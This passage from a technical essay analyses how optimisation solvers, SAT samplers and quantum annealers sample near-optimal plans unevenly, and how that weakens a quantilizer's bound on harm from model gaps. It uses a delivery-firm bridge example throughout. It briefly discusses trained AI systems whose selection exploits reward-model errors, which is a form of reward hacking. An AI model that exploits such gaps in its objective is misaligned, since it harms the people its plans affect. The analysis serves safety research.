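R = (1/|S|)/(1/N) = N/|S|

The near-optimal set contains qN plans. If the pool covers a fraction f of them and contains nothing else, then |S| = fqN and

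R = 1/(qf)

When f = 1, this equals the exact quantilizer's 1/q. In the million-plan example, a pool with f = 0.01 contains 100 of the 10,000 near-optimal plans, so R is 10,000 and the limit on expected cost rises from £100 to £10,000 a day. The expected cost reaches that limit if the pool contains all ten harmful plans, because the firm then picks one of them 10% of the time.

Shuffling the pool does not make sampling uniform over all near-optimal plans. Each of the 100 plans in the pool still has a probability of 1/100, and the other 9,900 near-optimal plans still have a probability of zero, however good the random-number generator is.

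With ε = 6, UniGen guarantees a factor of 7, before any allowance for retries. To match that, a pool would have to cover a seventh of the near-optimal set. A solver might manage this in our example, where a seventh is 1,429 plans, but in a problem with 2¹⁰⁰ near-optimal solutions it is about 1.8 × 10²⁹, far too many to list. A contributor to Gurobi's support forum likewise wrote in *What is the most efficient way to generate a random solution* that a truly random solution requires enumerating all the solutions first, which generally takes a lot of computation.

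The formula counts distinct plans, and pools often contain duplicates. Schulhof and colleagues tried using Gurobi's pool to find the smallest set of genes that a cancer treatment could target. Many of the solutions it returned had the same genes and differed only in the values of auxiliary variables. If 91 of the firm's 100 pool entries described one plan, that plan would be drawn with probability 91%, and R would be 910,000 instead of 10,000.

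Continuous variables cause a different problem, because Gurobi generally keeps only one of the solutions whose integer variables agree after its initial simplification. For the firm, this could mean one set of departure times for each set of routes. If γ also varies departure times continuously, there is again no bound on harm, because the pool contains only a few exact times.

If a solver runs out of time while searching for the n best plans, it can still report which of the plans it found are certain to be among the best. Suppose it has found 5,000 plans and can certify that 2,000 of them are the best 2,000. Drawing from those 2,000 would be exact quantilization with q = 0.002 and an R of 500. If the firm drew from all 5,000 instead, it would give up some proxy utility but get a stronger guarantee, with an R of 200, because R depends on the number of plans and not on their rank.

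If the base distribution γ is not uniform, the firm should pick from the pool in proportion to γ. R is then 1/γ(S), where γ(S) is the pool's total probability under γ. A pool of 100 plans that dispatchers often use can therefore have a much lower R than a pool of 100 plans they rarely use.

### Pools that vary from run to run

An incomplete pool does no damage to the bound if a fair process rebuilds it for every decision. Let π(a) be the probability that plan a gets into a pool of k distinct plans. The firm then picks a with probability π(a)/k, so

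R = (N/k)·max π(a)

If all qN near-optimal plans are equally likely to enter the pool, π(a) is k/(qN) for each of them, and R is 1/q. If at least one plan always enters the pool, R is N/k, the same as for a fixed pool.

A firm that builds a fair pool once and keeps it can be stuck with a much higher expected cost than average. A random pool of 100 near-optimal plans has about a 10% chance of including at least one of the ten harmful ones. Averaged over all the pools the firm might have drawn, the expected cost is £100 a day. But if the firm's pool contains one harmful plan, the expected cost is £1,000 a day until the firm replaces the pool.

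A solver's search method and the user's request determine which plans enter the pool. The table compares some common rules in the million-plan example, assuming that solver settings are fixed and one plan is picked uniformly from the resulting pool.

| Rule | R | Highest possible expected cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| First plan found | 1,000,000 | £100,000 |
| First 100 plans found | 10,000 | £10,000 |
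| 100 best plans | 10,000 | £10,000 |
| 100 most diverse near-optimal plans | 10,000 | £10,000 |
| All 10,000 near-optimal plans | 100 | £100 |

Choosing from the k best plans is exact quantilization with q = k/N. The 100 best plans out of a million give a 0.0001-quantilizer, which has the highest expected proxy utility possible for its R. But firms tend to choose k for convenience, without knowing N. A request for "the best 100 plans" sounds equally cautious whether there are 10,000 valid plans (R = 100) or 10¹⁸ (R = 10¹⁶).

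Choosing for diversity has the same R and also lowers proxy utility. *Diversity of solutions* (2026) defines the task as generating a set of near-optimal solutions that differ from one another as much as possible. A common measure of difference is the Hamming distance, the number of variables on which two solutions differ. Danna and Woodruff (2009), in *How to select a small set of diverse solutions*, start from a large collection of solutions and pick the most diverse small subset. Other methods add one solution at a time, each as far as possible from those already chosen.

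A diverse pool over-represents unusual plans by design, though it can look more representative than the 100 best plans. Suppose the 9,990 harmless near-optimal plans differ from one another in at most 10 variables, while each of the ten bridge plans differs from all of them in 60. Any set of 100 plans that maximizes the total distance between its members will then include all ten bridge plans. The firm would pick a bridge plan 10% of the time, compared with 0.1% under exact quantilization. The same over-representation is useful to a dispatcher who wants to see real alternatives.

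### Which solution comes first

A SAT solver usually stops at the first satisfying assignment it finds. It picks a variable, gives it a value and works out what other values follow. If it reaches a contradiction, it goes back and changes an earlier choice. The order of the variables and the value it tries first therefore determine which assignments it reaches first. Zeyen, Cordy and colleagues (2025) note in *Testing Uniform Random Samplers* that SAT solvers offer no guarantee of uniformity, because their purpose is to find one solution.

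Randomizing a solver's choices does not necessarily remove the bias. Ermon, Gomes and Selman (2012), in *Uniform Solution Sampling Using a Constraint Solver As an Oracle*, give the counterexample "x₁ or x₂". This formula has three solutions: both variables true, only x₁ true, and only x₂ true. Suppose the solver picks a variable at random and tosses a coin for its value. If the variable comes out false, the other must be true. If it comes out true, the solver tosses again for the other. "Both true" requires both tosses to come out true, so it has probability 1/4, while each of the other solutions has probability 3/8.

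For one clause, the largest ratio of a solution's probability to its probability under uniform sampling is 3/8 divided by 1/3, or 1.125. The ratios multiply, so with 100 such clauses, each on its own pair of variables, the largest ratio is 1.125¹⁰⁰, or about 130,000. The table shows how much larger the ratio gets with less randomness.

| How the solver chooses | Largest ratio, one clause | Largest ratio, 100 clauses |
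|---|---|---|
| Random order, random values | 1.125 | 130,000 |
| Fixed order, random values | 1.5 | 4 × 10¹⁷ |
| Fixed order, fixed values | 3 | 5 × 10⁴⁷ |

Clauses in real formulas share variables, so their ratios will not follow this pattern exactly, but the example shows that a slight bias in each choice can compound into an enormous one over a whole plan.

Solvers also use shortcuts that favour some solutions. Ermon and colleagues mention the pure-literal rule, which lets a solver safely set a variable to true if it never appears with "not" in the formula. Applying the rule to both variables in "x₁ or x₂" always gives "both true", which is the least likely solution when the solver chooses at random, so two sensible search methods can have opposite biases on the same formula.

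Modern solvers often restart by abandoning the current partial assignment, but they usually keep the clauses they have learned and often the last value of each variable. A restart is therefore not a fresh random draw, and the solver may return to much the same part of the search space.

### What random seeds change

Many solvers accept a random seed, a number that determines how they break ties and make other arbitrary choices. If the firm chooses a new seed every morning, P(a) is the share of seeds that lead the solver to plan a. A fixed seed gives one plan all the probability, so changing seeds can only keep R the same or lower it. Running more seeds gives a more accurate estimate of P but does not make P more uniform. *Balancing Scalability and Uniformity in SAT Witness Generator* notes that randomly seeded SAT solvers can be fast but produce highly skewed distributions.

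Schulhof and colleagues measured the distribution of Gurobi's solutions by collecting one optimal solution per random seed. They compared it with the distribution from their own method, which multiplies each objective coefficient by a random number very close to 1 so that different runs return different optimal solutions.

| Problem | Gurobi with different seeds | Gurobi with perturbed objectives |
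|---|---|---|
| stein15 | 1 optimum in 500 runs | 264 optima in 500 runs |
| vpm1 | 573 optima in 1,000 runs | 998 optima in 1,000 runs |
| pigeon-10 | 10 optima in 70 runs | 10 optima in 23 runs |
| Brain cancer targets | 5 optima in 397 runs | 5 optima in 9 runs |
| Ovarian cancer targets | 215 optima in 1,000 runs | 360 optima in 959 runs |

The most striking result is for stein15, where Gurobi returned the same optimum for all 500 random seeds. We can therefore be 95% confident that all the other optima together have a probability below about 0.6%. Since stein15 has at least 264 optima, the one Gurobi returned was at least 262 times as likely as it would be under uniform sampling. These runs did not use Gurobi's systematic search for the n best solutions, which might have found many more optima.

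In the brain cancer problem, a uniform sampler would need about 11 runs on average to find all five optima. When the solver was run with different seeds, the gene CELSR1 first appeared in the 397th solution. Earlier studies had found that this gene was more active in brain tumours than in the surrounding tissue, so researchers who stopped after 100 seeds would have missed a promising target.

A firm could collect the distinct plans from many seeds and pick uniformly from that list. This is better than using each run's plan directly, because a plan that turns up 400 times counts only once. If every near-optimal plan has some chance of appearing, the list will eventually be complete. But a plan that appears for one seed in a billion takes about a billion runs to find, and R is still 1/(qf) until the list is complete.

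Perturbing the objective spreads the probability more widely but does not make it uniform in general. Schulhof and colleagues state a theorem that their method finds every optimum with equal probability when the aim is to select as few items as possible and each item has the same cost. The theorem fails in a small example. Suppose a firm must open as few depots as possible, and the only valid pairs are 1 and 2, 1 and 3, and 4 and 5. With random perturbations, the pair 4 and 5 is cheapest in 38% of runs, and each of the others is cheapest in 31%. The two pairs that share depot 1 tend to be cheap in the same runs, when only one of them can be selected. The proof swaps the perturbed costs between depots and assumes that the corresponding pair is then cheapest, but the swap can make a third pair cheaper.

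### How evenly local search finds solutions

A local search program starts from a complete assignment, which may violate many constraints, and changes one variable at a time to repair it. Erenrich and Selman (2003), in *Sampling Combinatorial Spaces Using Biased Random Walks*, found that such programs can reach all the solutions of a formula but can sample some much more often than others. Wei, Erenrich and Selman (2004), in *Towards Efficient Sampling*, mixed the repair steps with steps from simulated annealing and reported nearly uniform sampling.

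Simulated annealing at a fixed temperature accepts some changes that make the assignment worse, and is more likely to accept them at higher temperatures. If it runs for long enough, it returns all solutions equally often. The mixed method, SampleSAT, is usually faster but has no such guarantee. Ermon and colleagues point out that one can construct formulas on which it is arbitrarily biased.

They tested both programs on three formulas with known solutions. They also made a harder version of each formula by adding 40 variables that all had to equal the same original variable. This leaves the number of solutions unchanged but divides them into two groups. A program that flips one variable at a time can cross between the groups only by passing through assignments that violate about 20 constraints.

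The table gives Pearson's chi-squared statistic, which measures how far the observed counts are from equal counts. For a uniform sampler, the statistic should be close to the number of solutions.

| Formula | Solutions | Draws | Simulated annealing | SampleSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics | 512 | 50,000 | 550 | 535 |
| Logistics with barrier | 512 | 50,000 | 50,496 | 178,860 |
| Graph colouring | 900 | 200,000 | 875 | 132,559 |
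| Graph colouring with barrier | 900 | 200,000 | 100,905 | 141,027 |
| Random formula | 48 | 5,000 | 37 | 970 |
| Random formula with barrier | 48 | 5,000 | 4,211 | 1,105 |

Simulated annealing was consistent with uniform sampling on all three original formulas, though it took about three hours on the logistics formula. SampleSAT was consistent with uniform sampling only on the logistics formula. On the formulas with barriers, both programs failed every time.

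The logistics result suggests how simulated annealing failed. A program that drew evenly from only half the solutions would have a chi-squared statistic slightly above the number of draws, and the measured value was 50,496 for 50,000 draws. The program probably started on one side of the barrier and stayed there. If so, its samples would have looked even to anyone who did not know about the other 256 solutions.

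Restarting from a random assignment helps if the two groups of solutions are the same size, because about half the starts fall on each side of the barrier between them. If the sizes differ, it causes a new bias. Ermon and colleagues built a formula with one isolated solution on one side of a barrier and a large cluster on the other. SampleSAT, which uses restarts, returned the isolated solution about half the time. If the cluster has 256 solutions, the isolated one is about 128 times as likely as under uniform sampling. For a cluster of a million, the ratio would be about 500,000. With restarts, a solution's probability depends on how many starting points lead to it, which may have little to do with how many other solutions are nearby.

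### How evenly quantum annealers find solutions

A quantum annealer is a device that represents each yes-or-no variable as a quantum bit. It starts with a magnetic field that puts the bits into a mixture of all possible states, then slowly reduces the field while strengthening the interactions that encode the problem. Ideally, the bits end in a lowest-energy state, which corresponds to an optimal solution. If several optimal solutions exist, one can count how often the device returns each.

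In *Exponentially Biased Ground-State Sampling of Quantum Annealing Machines with Transverse-Field Driving Hamiltonians*, Mandrà, Zhu and Katzgraber (2016) measured how often the D-Wave 2X, a quantum annealer, found each optimal solution to problems of up to 968 bits. They ran each problem 100,000 times. Two classical algorithms found each problem's optimal solutions about equally often, while the annealer found some more than 100 times as often as others. Neither making each run ten times as long nor adding random noise to the problem reduced this difference much.

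A 100-fold difference in probability between the most common and rarest solutions does not determine R. The most common solution is only slightly more likely than under uniform sampling if most solutions are common and a few are rare, but it can be nearly 100 times as likely if the rest are all rare. Undersampling a few solutions can therefore leave the bound on harm almost unchanged, although a user who wanted those solutions would rarely get them.

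Mandrà and colleagues suspected that the magnetic field caused the biased sampling and hoped that more complex ways of driving the bits would help. *Uncertain fate of fair sampling in quantum annealing* (2018) tested this idea in simulations. More complex drivers improved sampling for some small problems, but the bias remained in several others. The paper concludes that quantum annealers are poorly suited to sampling unless further processing corrects their output.

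Newer quantum annealing hardware is still biased. In October 2026, Hitomi and Ohzeki's *Optimization versus fair sampling in quantum annealing* reported tests of a D-Wave Advantage processor on a family of ring-shaped problems whose optimal solutions could all be worked out. On a problem with 166 optimal solutions, the processor found an optimal solution in 39% of runs, compared with 2% for simulated annealing. Across 3,000 runs it found 164 of the 166, but it found some more often than others, with a total variation distance from uniform of 0.300.

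On a problem with 160 optimal solutions, the processor again found an optimal solution more often than simulated annealing, in 87% of runs against 52%. Its distance from uniform was also larger, at 0.317 against 0.136. Chance accounts for much of simulated annealing's distance, since a perfectly uniform sampler would typically show about 0.13 over the same number of optimal results, roughly 1,560. For the processor's 2,600 or so optimal results, chance would explain only about 0.10, so most of its distance reflects actual bias.

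The simplest case has two optimal solutions, each the opposite of the other. Simulated annealing returned them almost equally often, while the processor returned one 92% of the time and the other 8%. Hitomi and Ohzeki also found that pausing partway through a run raised the success rate from 42% to 86% on one problem without reducing the bias. A firm that tuned its solver by success rate alone would see a large improvement but would not see that the sampling was as uneven as before.

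Similar results hold for the quantum approximate optimization algorithm (QAOA), which runs on general-purpose quantum computers. *Biased Degenerate Ground-State Sampling of Small Ising Models with Converged QAOA* (2024) examines QAOA's bias among equally good solutions and describes simulated annealing as generally uniform by comparison. The results from the ring problems fit that description, but the barrier experiments of Ermon and colleagues show that simulated annealing is not always uniform.

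*Fair sampling with temperature-targeted QAOA based on quantum-classical correspondence theory* (2026) modifies QAOA, which normally minimizes energy, to target the distribution that a physical system would have at a fixed temperature. In that distribution, solutions of equal energy are equally likely. In numerical tests on a small problem with three pairs of optimal solutions, the modified version came close to returning the pairs equally often. It also returns worse solutions some of the time, because they have some probability at any temperature above zero.

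## When does a solver's bias favour solutions that exploit gaps in the model?

A biased solver loses the quantilizer's worst-case bound whichever plans it favours, but its average harm rises only if those plans are more harmful than average. In the million-plan example, a solver that favoured ten harmful plans cost £50,000 a day, while an equally uneven one that favoured ten harmless plans cost about £50. The gap between the solver's expected cost and the exact quantilizer's £100 is the covariance between a plan's cost and the solver's probability of choosing it relative to the quantilizer's.

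### Bias and harm as a covariance

Let Q be the distribution of the exact quantilizer and P the selection distribution, and suppose the solver never returns a plan that Q excludes. The ratio w(a) = P(a)/Q(a) is how many times too often the solver returns plan a. Its average under Q is 1, because the solver's probabilities add up to 1. The expected cost under P is therefore

E_P[c] = Σ Q(a)·w(a)·c(a) = E_Q[w·c]

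The covariance of w and c under Q is the average of their product minus the product of their averages:

Cov_Q(w, c) = E_Q[w·c] − 1·E_Q[c] = E_P[c] − E_Q[c]

Rearranging gives

E_P[c] = E_Q[c] + Cov_Q(P/Q, c)

This is exact for any hidden cost. The covariance is £49,900 for the solver that favours the harmful plans and about −£50 for the one that favours harmless plans. (If a solver sometimes returns plans outside the near-optimal set, their cost needs a separate term.)

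The covariance of w and the cost is also their correlation multiplied by their standard deviations. The standard deviation of w, which is the square root of the chi-squared divergence of P from Q, is about 15.8 for both solvers. The standard deviation of the cost is about £3,160, so bias of this size can change the expected cost by at most about £49,900. The correlation is 1 for the first solver and −0.001 for the second. The unevenness of a solver's sampling therefore limits how much harm its bias can add, but doesn't determine the actual amount. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes a similar distinction for trained AI systems. Under a suitable assumption, a system's distance from its starting point limits how much the written reward can overstate the true one, but a system that has moved further doesn't necessarily have a larger error.

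If the ten plans a solver favours are unrelated to harm, as if drawn at random from the 10,000, the covariance averages zero across all such solvers. But a firm with one solver is in the same position as a firm that keeps one random pool. About one such solver in a hundred favours a harmful plan, at an expected cost of about £5,000 a day or more.

Bias unrelated to the model's gaps is also more dangerous when harm builds up over repeated draws. Suppose 0.1% of near-optimal plans send a heavy van over a bridge, which collapses if the van crosses it seven days in a row. With a fresh uniform draw each day, the chance of this happening in a given week is 10⁻²¹. If the solver returns the same plan every day, there is a 0.1% chance that the plan uses the bridge and the bridge collapses within a week.

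Arbitrary solver settings may happen to favour harmful solutions. If a SAT solver tries "false" first and each variable stands for an optional rest break, it will tend to find plans with few breaks. If the modeller had instead defined each variable as "skip this break", the solver would tend to find plans with many breaks.

### Scores that are too high

Ranking by proxy utility is a more systematic reason to expect a positive covariance. Smith and Winkler (2006) show in *The Optimizer's Curse* that when people choose the option with the highest estimated value, it is on average worth less than its estimate, even if each estimate is unbiased. This is because an option is more likely to rank first if its value has been overestimated. Suppose three options are all worth zero and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate then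 averages 0.85, all of it error. With 30 options, it averages about 2, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

If the firm's million plans were all equally good and their estimated values had errors of this kind, the average overestimate would be 2.7 standard deviations for the exact 0.01-quantilizer, 4.0 for a random pick from the 100 best plans, and 4.9 for the single best. The quantilizer is also subject to the curse because it ranks plans by estimated value, but picking from the very top makes the overestimate larger.

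In Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper, the expected disappointment from the optimizer's curse shrinks as the options' true values move further apart. Near-optimal plans probably have similar true values, so the curse may be particularly strong among them.

Auction experiments have measured a related effect, the winner's curse. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites a review of classroom auctions in which students bid for a jar worth $8.00, and the winning bid averaged $10.01. In other experiments, groups of three or four bidders made some profit, while groups of six or seven lost money. The paper adds that if the options have different biases, selection favours the most biased as well as the luckiest. A model gap is a bias of this kind, because it makes the model overrate the same plans every time.

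Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show how large the overestimate can be in a realistic assignment problem. They simulated matching refugees to cities with limited places, and designed the simulation so that no assignment could raise expected employment above that of random assignment. A standard method, which fitted a predictive model, optimized the assignment and then evaluated the result using predictions, reported gains of around 60%. They also prove that such errors can be arbitrarily large even if the model is accurate on held-out data and separate samples are used to choose and evaluate the policy. This can happen because the model's bias may be small on past assignments but large on the ones the optimizer picks.

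Disappointment is not the same as damage, however. In that simulation, the optimized assignment was no worse for the refugees than a random one. Ranking by proxy utility increases harm only if hidden harm goes with a higher score. To see when it does, let V = U − c be the true value of a plan. Then

Cov_Q(U, c) = Cov_Q(V + c, c) = Var_Q(c) + Cov_Q(V, c)

If hidden cost is unrelated to true value, the last term is zero, so plans with higher hidden cost tend to have higher scores. If causing harm doesn't improve a plan's score on the written objective, the two terms cancel. For example, ranking by driving time does not select for a van waking a street at five in the morning if that saves no driving time. It does select for crossing the bridge, because that saves time.

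Even if the covariance is positive across the whole near-optimal set, the best few plans might be harmless. But if the gap is a missing constraint that would lower the best available score, every top-scoring plan violates that constraint. How often real model gaps are of this kind is unknown.

### Corner points and small errors in the data

Many solvers rely on linear programming, in which the objective and constraints are linear and the variables can take fractional values. The acceptable solutions then form a region with flat sides. If a best solution exists, there is usually one at a corner of this region, and the widely used simplex method finds it by moving from corner to corner. At a corner, several constraints hold with nothing to spare, so a small error in the data can make the solution unacceptable.

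Suppose a delivery is due by 8:00, the van may leave at any time between 6:00 and 6:30, and the model gives the drive as 90 minutes. If the firm minimizes the driver's wait on arrival, the solver chooses 6:30. The delivery is then late if the drive takes one minute longer than modelled. A departure time drawn uniformly from the half-hour would leave 15 minutes to spare on average.

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000), in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, looked for this fragility in 90 linear programs from NETLIB, a public collection. As they explain in *Robust optimization* (2002), they treated simple fractions and the coefficients of equality constraints as exact. They treated other coefficients, such as 8.598819, as uncertain because they assumed these were measurements or forecasts. They solved each problem with CPLEX, then changed the uncertain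 coefficients at random by up to 0.01%.

In 13 of the 90 problems, the original solution now violated some constraint by more than 50% of the constraint's limit (its right-hand side). The violation exceeded 100% in six of those 13 problems and reached 210,000% in one, PILOT4 (Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, *Robust Optimization*, 2009).

They also examine one PILOT4 constraint, which requires a value of at least 23.4. CPLEX's solution gives exactly that minimum, by subtracting uncertain terms totalling about 104,935 from an exact term of about 104,958. Errors of 0.1% in the uncertain terms can total about 105, or 450% of the minimum. With random errors of up to 0.1%, the solution violated the constraint half the time, and by more than 150% of the minimum in 18% of cases.

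Optimization can produce the same fragility outside linear programming. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski computed the stiffest framework of bars for a given load. A different load, only 1% as strong, could bend it 17 times as much by their measure. The optimizer had exploited a gap in the model by saving material wherever the model included no force. A second design, made to withstand small stray loads as well, was only 0.24% less stiff under the main load.

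The NETLIB problems also had more robust solutions close to the optimum, since protecting against errors of 0.1% never worsened the objective by more than 1%. So a solver can return a fragile solution even when robust ones are near-optimal. But the study did not estimate what share of near-optimal solutions are robust, so it does not give the covariance. Some of the fragility may also be unrelated to corners. *Revisiting Degeneracy, Strict Feasibility, Stability, in Linear Programming* (2022) finds NETLIB problems in which no solution satisfies every inequality strictly, so uniform sampling cannot avoid the boundary.

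A solver's bias toward corners matters less when a plan consists entirely of yes-or-no choices. Each combination of choices is then a corner of a many-dimensional cube, so a uniform sampler also returns corners. The bias matters mainly for continuous quantities such as departure times and loads.

### Solutions that exist only within tolerances

Most solvers use rounded arithmetic and accept small violations of the constraints. By default, according to Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling*, Gurobi allows a constraint to be off by 10⁻⁶ and a whole-number variable by 10⁻⁵. Such small violations can have large effects. Suppose hiring an extra van costs a fixed fee, and a yes-or-no variable y records whether the firm hires it. To stop an unhired van from carrying anything, modellers often write

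load ≤ 1,000,000·y

Suppose a model limits a van's load to 1,000,000y, where y is 1 if the van is used and 0 if it isn't. If y is 0.0000099999, Gurobi treats it as zero, and the van can carry a load of 9.999 at almost no cost. Gurobi's *IntegralityFocus* calls this a trickle flow. Replacing 1,000,000 with 1,000 reduces the permitted load to about 0.01.

Gurobi states that its solver does not explicitly search for slightly invalid solutions, but the search can still favour them because avoiding the fee improves the objective. *Automating Idealness Proofs for Binary Programs with Application to Rectangle Packing* (2026) describes a case in which Gurobi kept finding trivial improvements within its tolerances. Turning off the search methods responsible and changing some other settings made the program orders of magnitude faster.

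In *Analyzing the numerical correctness of branch-and-bound decisions for mixed-integer programming*, Hoen and Gleixner (2024) used exact arithmetic to check a basic version of the academic solver SCIP. On 57 easy problems, they could convert every solution SCIP accepted into an exactly valid one. On 12 of 50 problems chosen for their numerical difficulty, SCIP accepted a solution that they could not convert. Some of these false solutions looked far better than any valid one. For a minimization problem called BERND2, SCIP reported a best value of 11,209, while the true one was 113,091. For another problem, it reported a solution although none existed, then correctly found none after the researchers reordered the variables and constraints.

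Loosening or removing a constraint can never make the best score worse. Whether the added solutions do harm depends on what the constraint protects. Exceeding a bridge's weight limit by a millionth of a tonne, for example, will not matter.

Unlike a missing weight limit, a tolerance error results in a plan that violates the model's stated constraints, so a verifier that uses exact arithmetic can reject the plan. For linear models with fractional or whole-number data, *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025) introduces a solving mode that uses no tolerances.

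### A schedule with a missing limit

A small example shows how the choice of rule affects harm. The delivery firm schedules a week of trips to a village beyond the old bridge. Each trip by the large van earns £30 and puts two tonnes on the bridge, while each trip by the small van earns £20 and puts one tonne on it. Each van can make up to ten trips, and the driver has time for 15 in total. If more than 23 tonnes cross the bridge in a week, it cracks, at a cost of £100,000, but the model leaves this out.

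The recorded constraints allow 106 schedules, and the near-optimal set consists of the 22 that earn at least £320. Three of these crack the bridge:

- ten large-van trips and five small-van trips, earning £400;
- nine and six, earning £390;
- ten and four, earning £380.

The harmful schedules include the two highest earners and one of the two schedules tied for third. If γ is uniform over the 106 schedules, its expected cost is about £2,830 a week. The exact quantilizer picks a harmful schedule with probability 3/22, so its expected cost is about £13,600 a week.

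A solver that returns the best schedule always picks one that cracks the bridge. A random pick from the four best schedules cracks it 75% of the time, so the covariance is about £61,000. Only the highest-earning of the near-optimal region's four corners is harmful, so picking a corner at random gives a 25% chance of harm. Maximizing a random linear objective over the region leads to that corner 12.5% of the time, slightly less often than a uniform draw picks a harmful schedule. In this example, a preference for corners causes serious harm only when combined with the written objective.

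Now suppose that three of the 22 schedules are harmful because they clash with roadworks, regardless of weight, and that any three are equally likely to be the harmful ones. Every rule then has the same average chance of harm, 3/22, because the schedules it favours are no more or less likely to be harmful than the others. The table compares the rules in both cases and adds the worst possible placement of the three harmful schedules.

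| How the firm chooses | Harm with the missing weight limit | Average harm with random placement | Harm with the worst placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly from all 22 | 13.6% | 13.6% | 13.6% |
| Best schedule | 100% | 13.6% | 100% |
| Uniformly from the four best | 75% | 13.6% | 75% |
| Uniformly from the four corners | 25% | 13.6% | 75% |
| Corner found with a random objective | 12.5% | 13.6% | 87.5% |
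| Uniformly from the four most diverse | 0% | 13.6% | 75% |
| Uniformly from the four lowest earners | 0% | 13.6% | 75% |

Two of the biased rules cause no harm when the weight limit is missing from the model. The four lowest-earning schedules in the near-optimal set put at most 21 tonnes on the bridge. A solver that stops at the first schedule that meets the cut-off might therefore be safer here than one that keeps improving its schedule.

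The four most diverse schedules, measured by the total difference in trip numbers, combine many trips by one van with few by the other, and none exceeds the limit. In the earlier example of a diverse pool, the bridge plans were the unusual ones, and selecting for diversity made them a hundred times as likely. People may well be more likely to overlook a model gap in unusual plans, since they have less experience of them, but the two examples show that selecting for diversity can increase or reduce harm.

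### Has anyone measured the covariance?

Directly measuring whether a solver favours solutions that exploit gaps in the model requires the hidden harm of every near-optimal solution and the probability that the solver returns it. Nobody appears to have published such a measurement for an optimization solver. The NETLIB study measured the fragility of only one solution per problem. The studies of uneven sampling in solvers and quantum annealers counted how often each solution appeared but did not assign the solutions any hidden harm.

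Software testing provides a closer example. *Test them all, is it worth it?* (2017) built and tested every configuration of JHipster, a program that generates web applications from a menu of options, and found which ones failed. JHipster's developers routinely tested 12 configurations that they considered representative, and none of these failed. If a failure counts as a cost of 1, the expected cost of picking from the 12 is zero. The covariance, relative to a uniform draw from all configurations, is therefore the negative of the overall failure rate.

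This is probably because the developers ran those 12 after every change to the code, so they would have noticed and fixed any failures. Something similar may be true of delivery plans. If dispatchers use some routes every week, they have probably found most of the weak bridges on them, so a solver biased towards those routes could be safer than a uniform sampler.

*Privacy Without Regret* (2026), a paper on language models, defines a closely related quantity, the hacking gap, as the average error of the reward model on the answers that a selection method picks. If the errors average zero on the original model's answers, the gap equals the covariance between the error and the density ratio relative to that model. For normally distributed errors, the paper proves that the gap grows without limit under best-of-N as N increases. For a variant that makes the choice more random, the gap levels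 off at σ_r²/σ, where σ_r is the standard deviation of the errors and σ sets the amount of randomness.

To measure the covariance for a solver, researchers could take scheduling problems small enough to list every solution, delete one known constraint at a time and treat violations of it as the hidden cost. They could then run the solver with many random seeds and check whether it returns violating solutions more often than a uniform sampler does. The result might differ between constraints, since a solver that favours heavy loads may also avoid long shifts. Even many such measurements would cover only constraints that somebody had thought to write down, and the constraints that modellers overlook may be of a different kind.

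## Can testing show that a sampler is close enough to uniform?

A firm that cannot prove how its sampler chooses plans might test it by drawing many plans for the same problem and comparing them with what uniform sampling would give. Such tests quickly catch badly biased samplers. But the quantilizer's bound depends on the largest density ratio, and a plan can have an enormous ratio and still be too rare to turn up in any test.

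### How many draws it takes to notice a favoured plan

If a sampler returns a plan with probability p, the plan first appears after 1/p draws on average. The chance that m draws all miss it is (1 − p)^m, or about e^(−pm), so the firm needs about 3/p draws for a 95% chance of seeing it.

If a sampler returns one particular harmful plan 1% of the time and otherwise draws uniformly from the best 10,000, the harmful plan will probably appear within 300 draws. But in a problem with 2¹⁰⁰ solutions, a plan that the sampler returns a million times too often still has a probability of only 8 × 10⁻²⁵ per draw. At a billion draws a second, it would take about 40 million years to appear. Such a plan is a concern only if the firm cannot put an upper bound on the plan's cost.

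Drawing a plan once also doesn't show that the sampler favours it, because every draw returns some plan. With plain draws, the main evidence of bias is that some plans repeat too soon. A uniform sampler of N solutions starts repeating itself after roughly √N draws. *On Testing of Uniform Samplers* (Chakraborty and Meel, 2019) cites a proof that every test based only on plain draws needs a number of draws that grows with √N. Some of the formulas used in the paper had about 2⁹⁰ solutions, for which √N is about 35 trillion.

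### Comparing two solutions at a time

Chakraborty and Meel get round this limit with a test called Barbarik. It needs a trusted uniform sampler, which may be slow, and it must be able to run the sampler under test on altered versions of the formula. It then works as follows:

1. Draw one solution from the sampler under test and one from the trusted sampler.
2. Build a new formula that allows only these two solutions. Extra variables give each of them the same number of satisfying assignments, so a uniform sampler would return them equally often.
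3. Run the sampler under test on the new formula several dozen times or more, and reject it if it returns one of the two much too often.
4. Repeat with new pairs, and accept the sampler if no pair leads to a rejection.

The method works because a biased sampler tends to return the solutions it oversamples, while the trusted sampler mostly returns solutions that the biased one undersamples. A pair with one solution from each sampler will therefore often contain one oversampled and one undersampled solution. Comparing the two solutions takes the same number of draws whether the formula has a thousand solutions or 2⁹⁰.

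In the first experiments, Barbarik accepted UniGen2 on all 101 formulas, after 1.73 million draws on each. It rejected two samplers that have no proof of near-uniformity, with at most 250 draws per formula. One was the Search Tree Sampler (STS), which Ermon and colleagues proposed in 2012. The other was QuickSampler, which generates inputs for software tests by making random changes to solutions. Earlier statistical comparisons had not distinguished the three samplers.

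The theory behind a rejection assumes what researchers now call subquery consistency. If the sampler makes one solution five times as likely as another on the original formula, it must do the same on a version of the formula restricted to those two solutions. Meel, Pote and Chakraborty (2020), in *On Testing of Samplers*, point out that nobody knows how to test this assumption. A solver might well violate it, because its bias comes from the path of its search, and that path is very different when the problem has only two solutions.

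### What acceptance rules out

Barbarik uses two different measures of distance. It is guaranteed to accept, with high probability, a sampler that gives every solution a probability within a factor of 1 ± ε of uniform. Its guarantee of rejection covers only samplers whose absolute differences from uniform sum to at least η. This sum is twice the total variation distance, so it is at most 2. Barbarik offers no guarantee for samplers that meet neither condition. Meel and colleagues chose this design to be more lenient toward samplers without formal guarantees.

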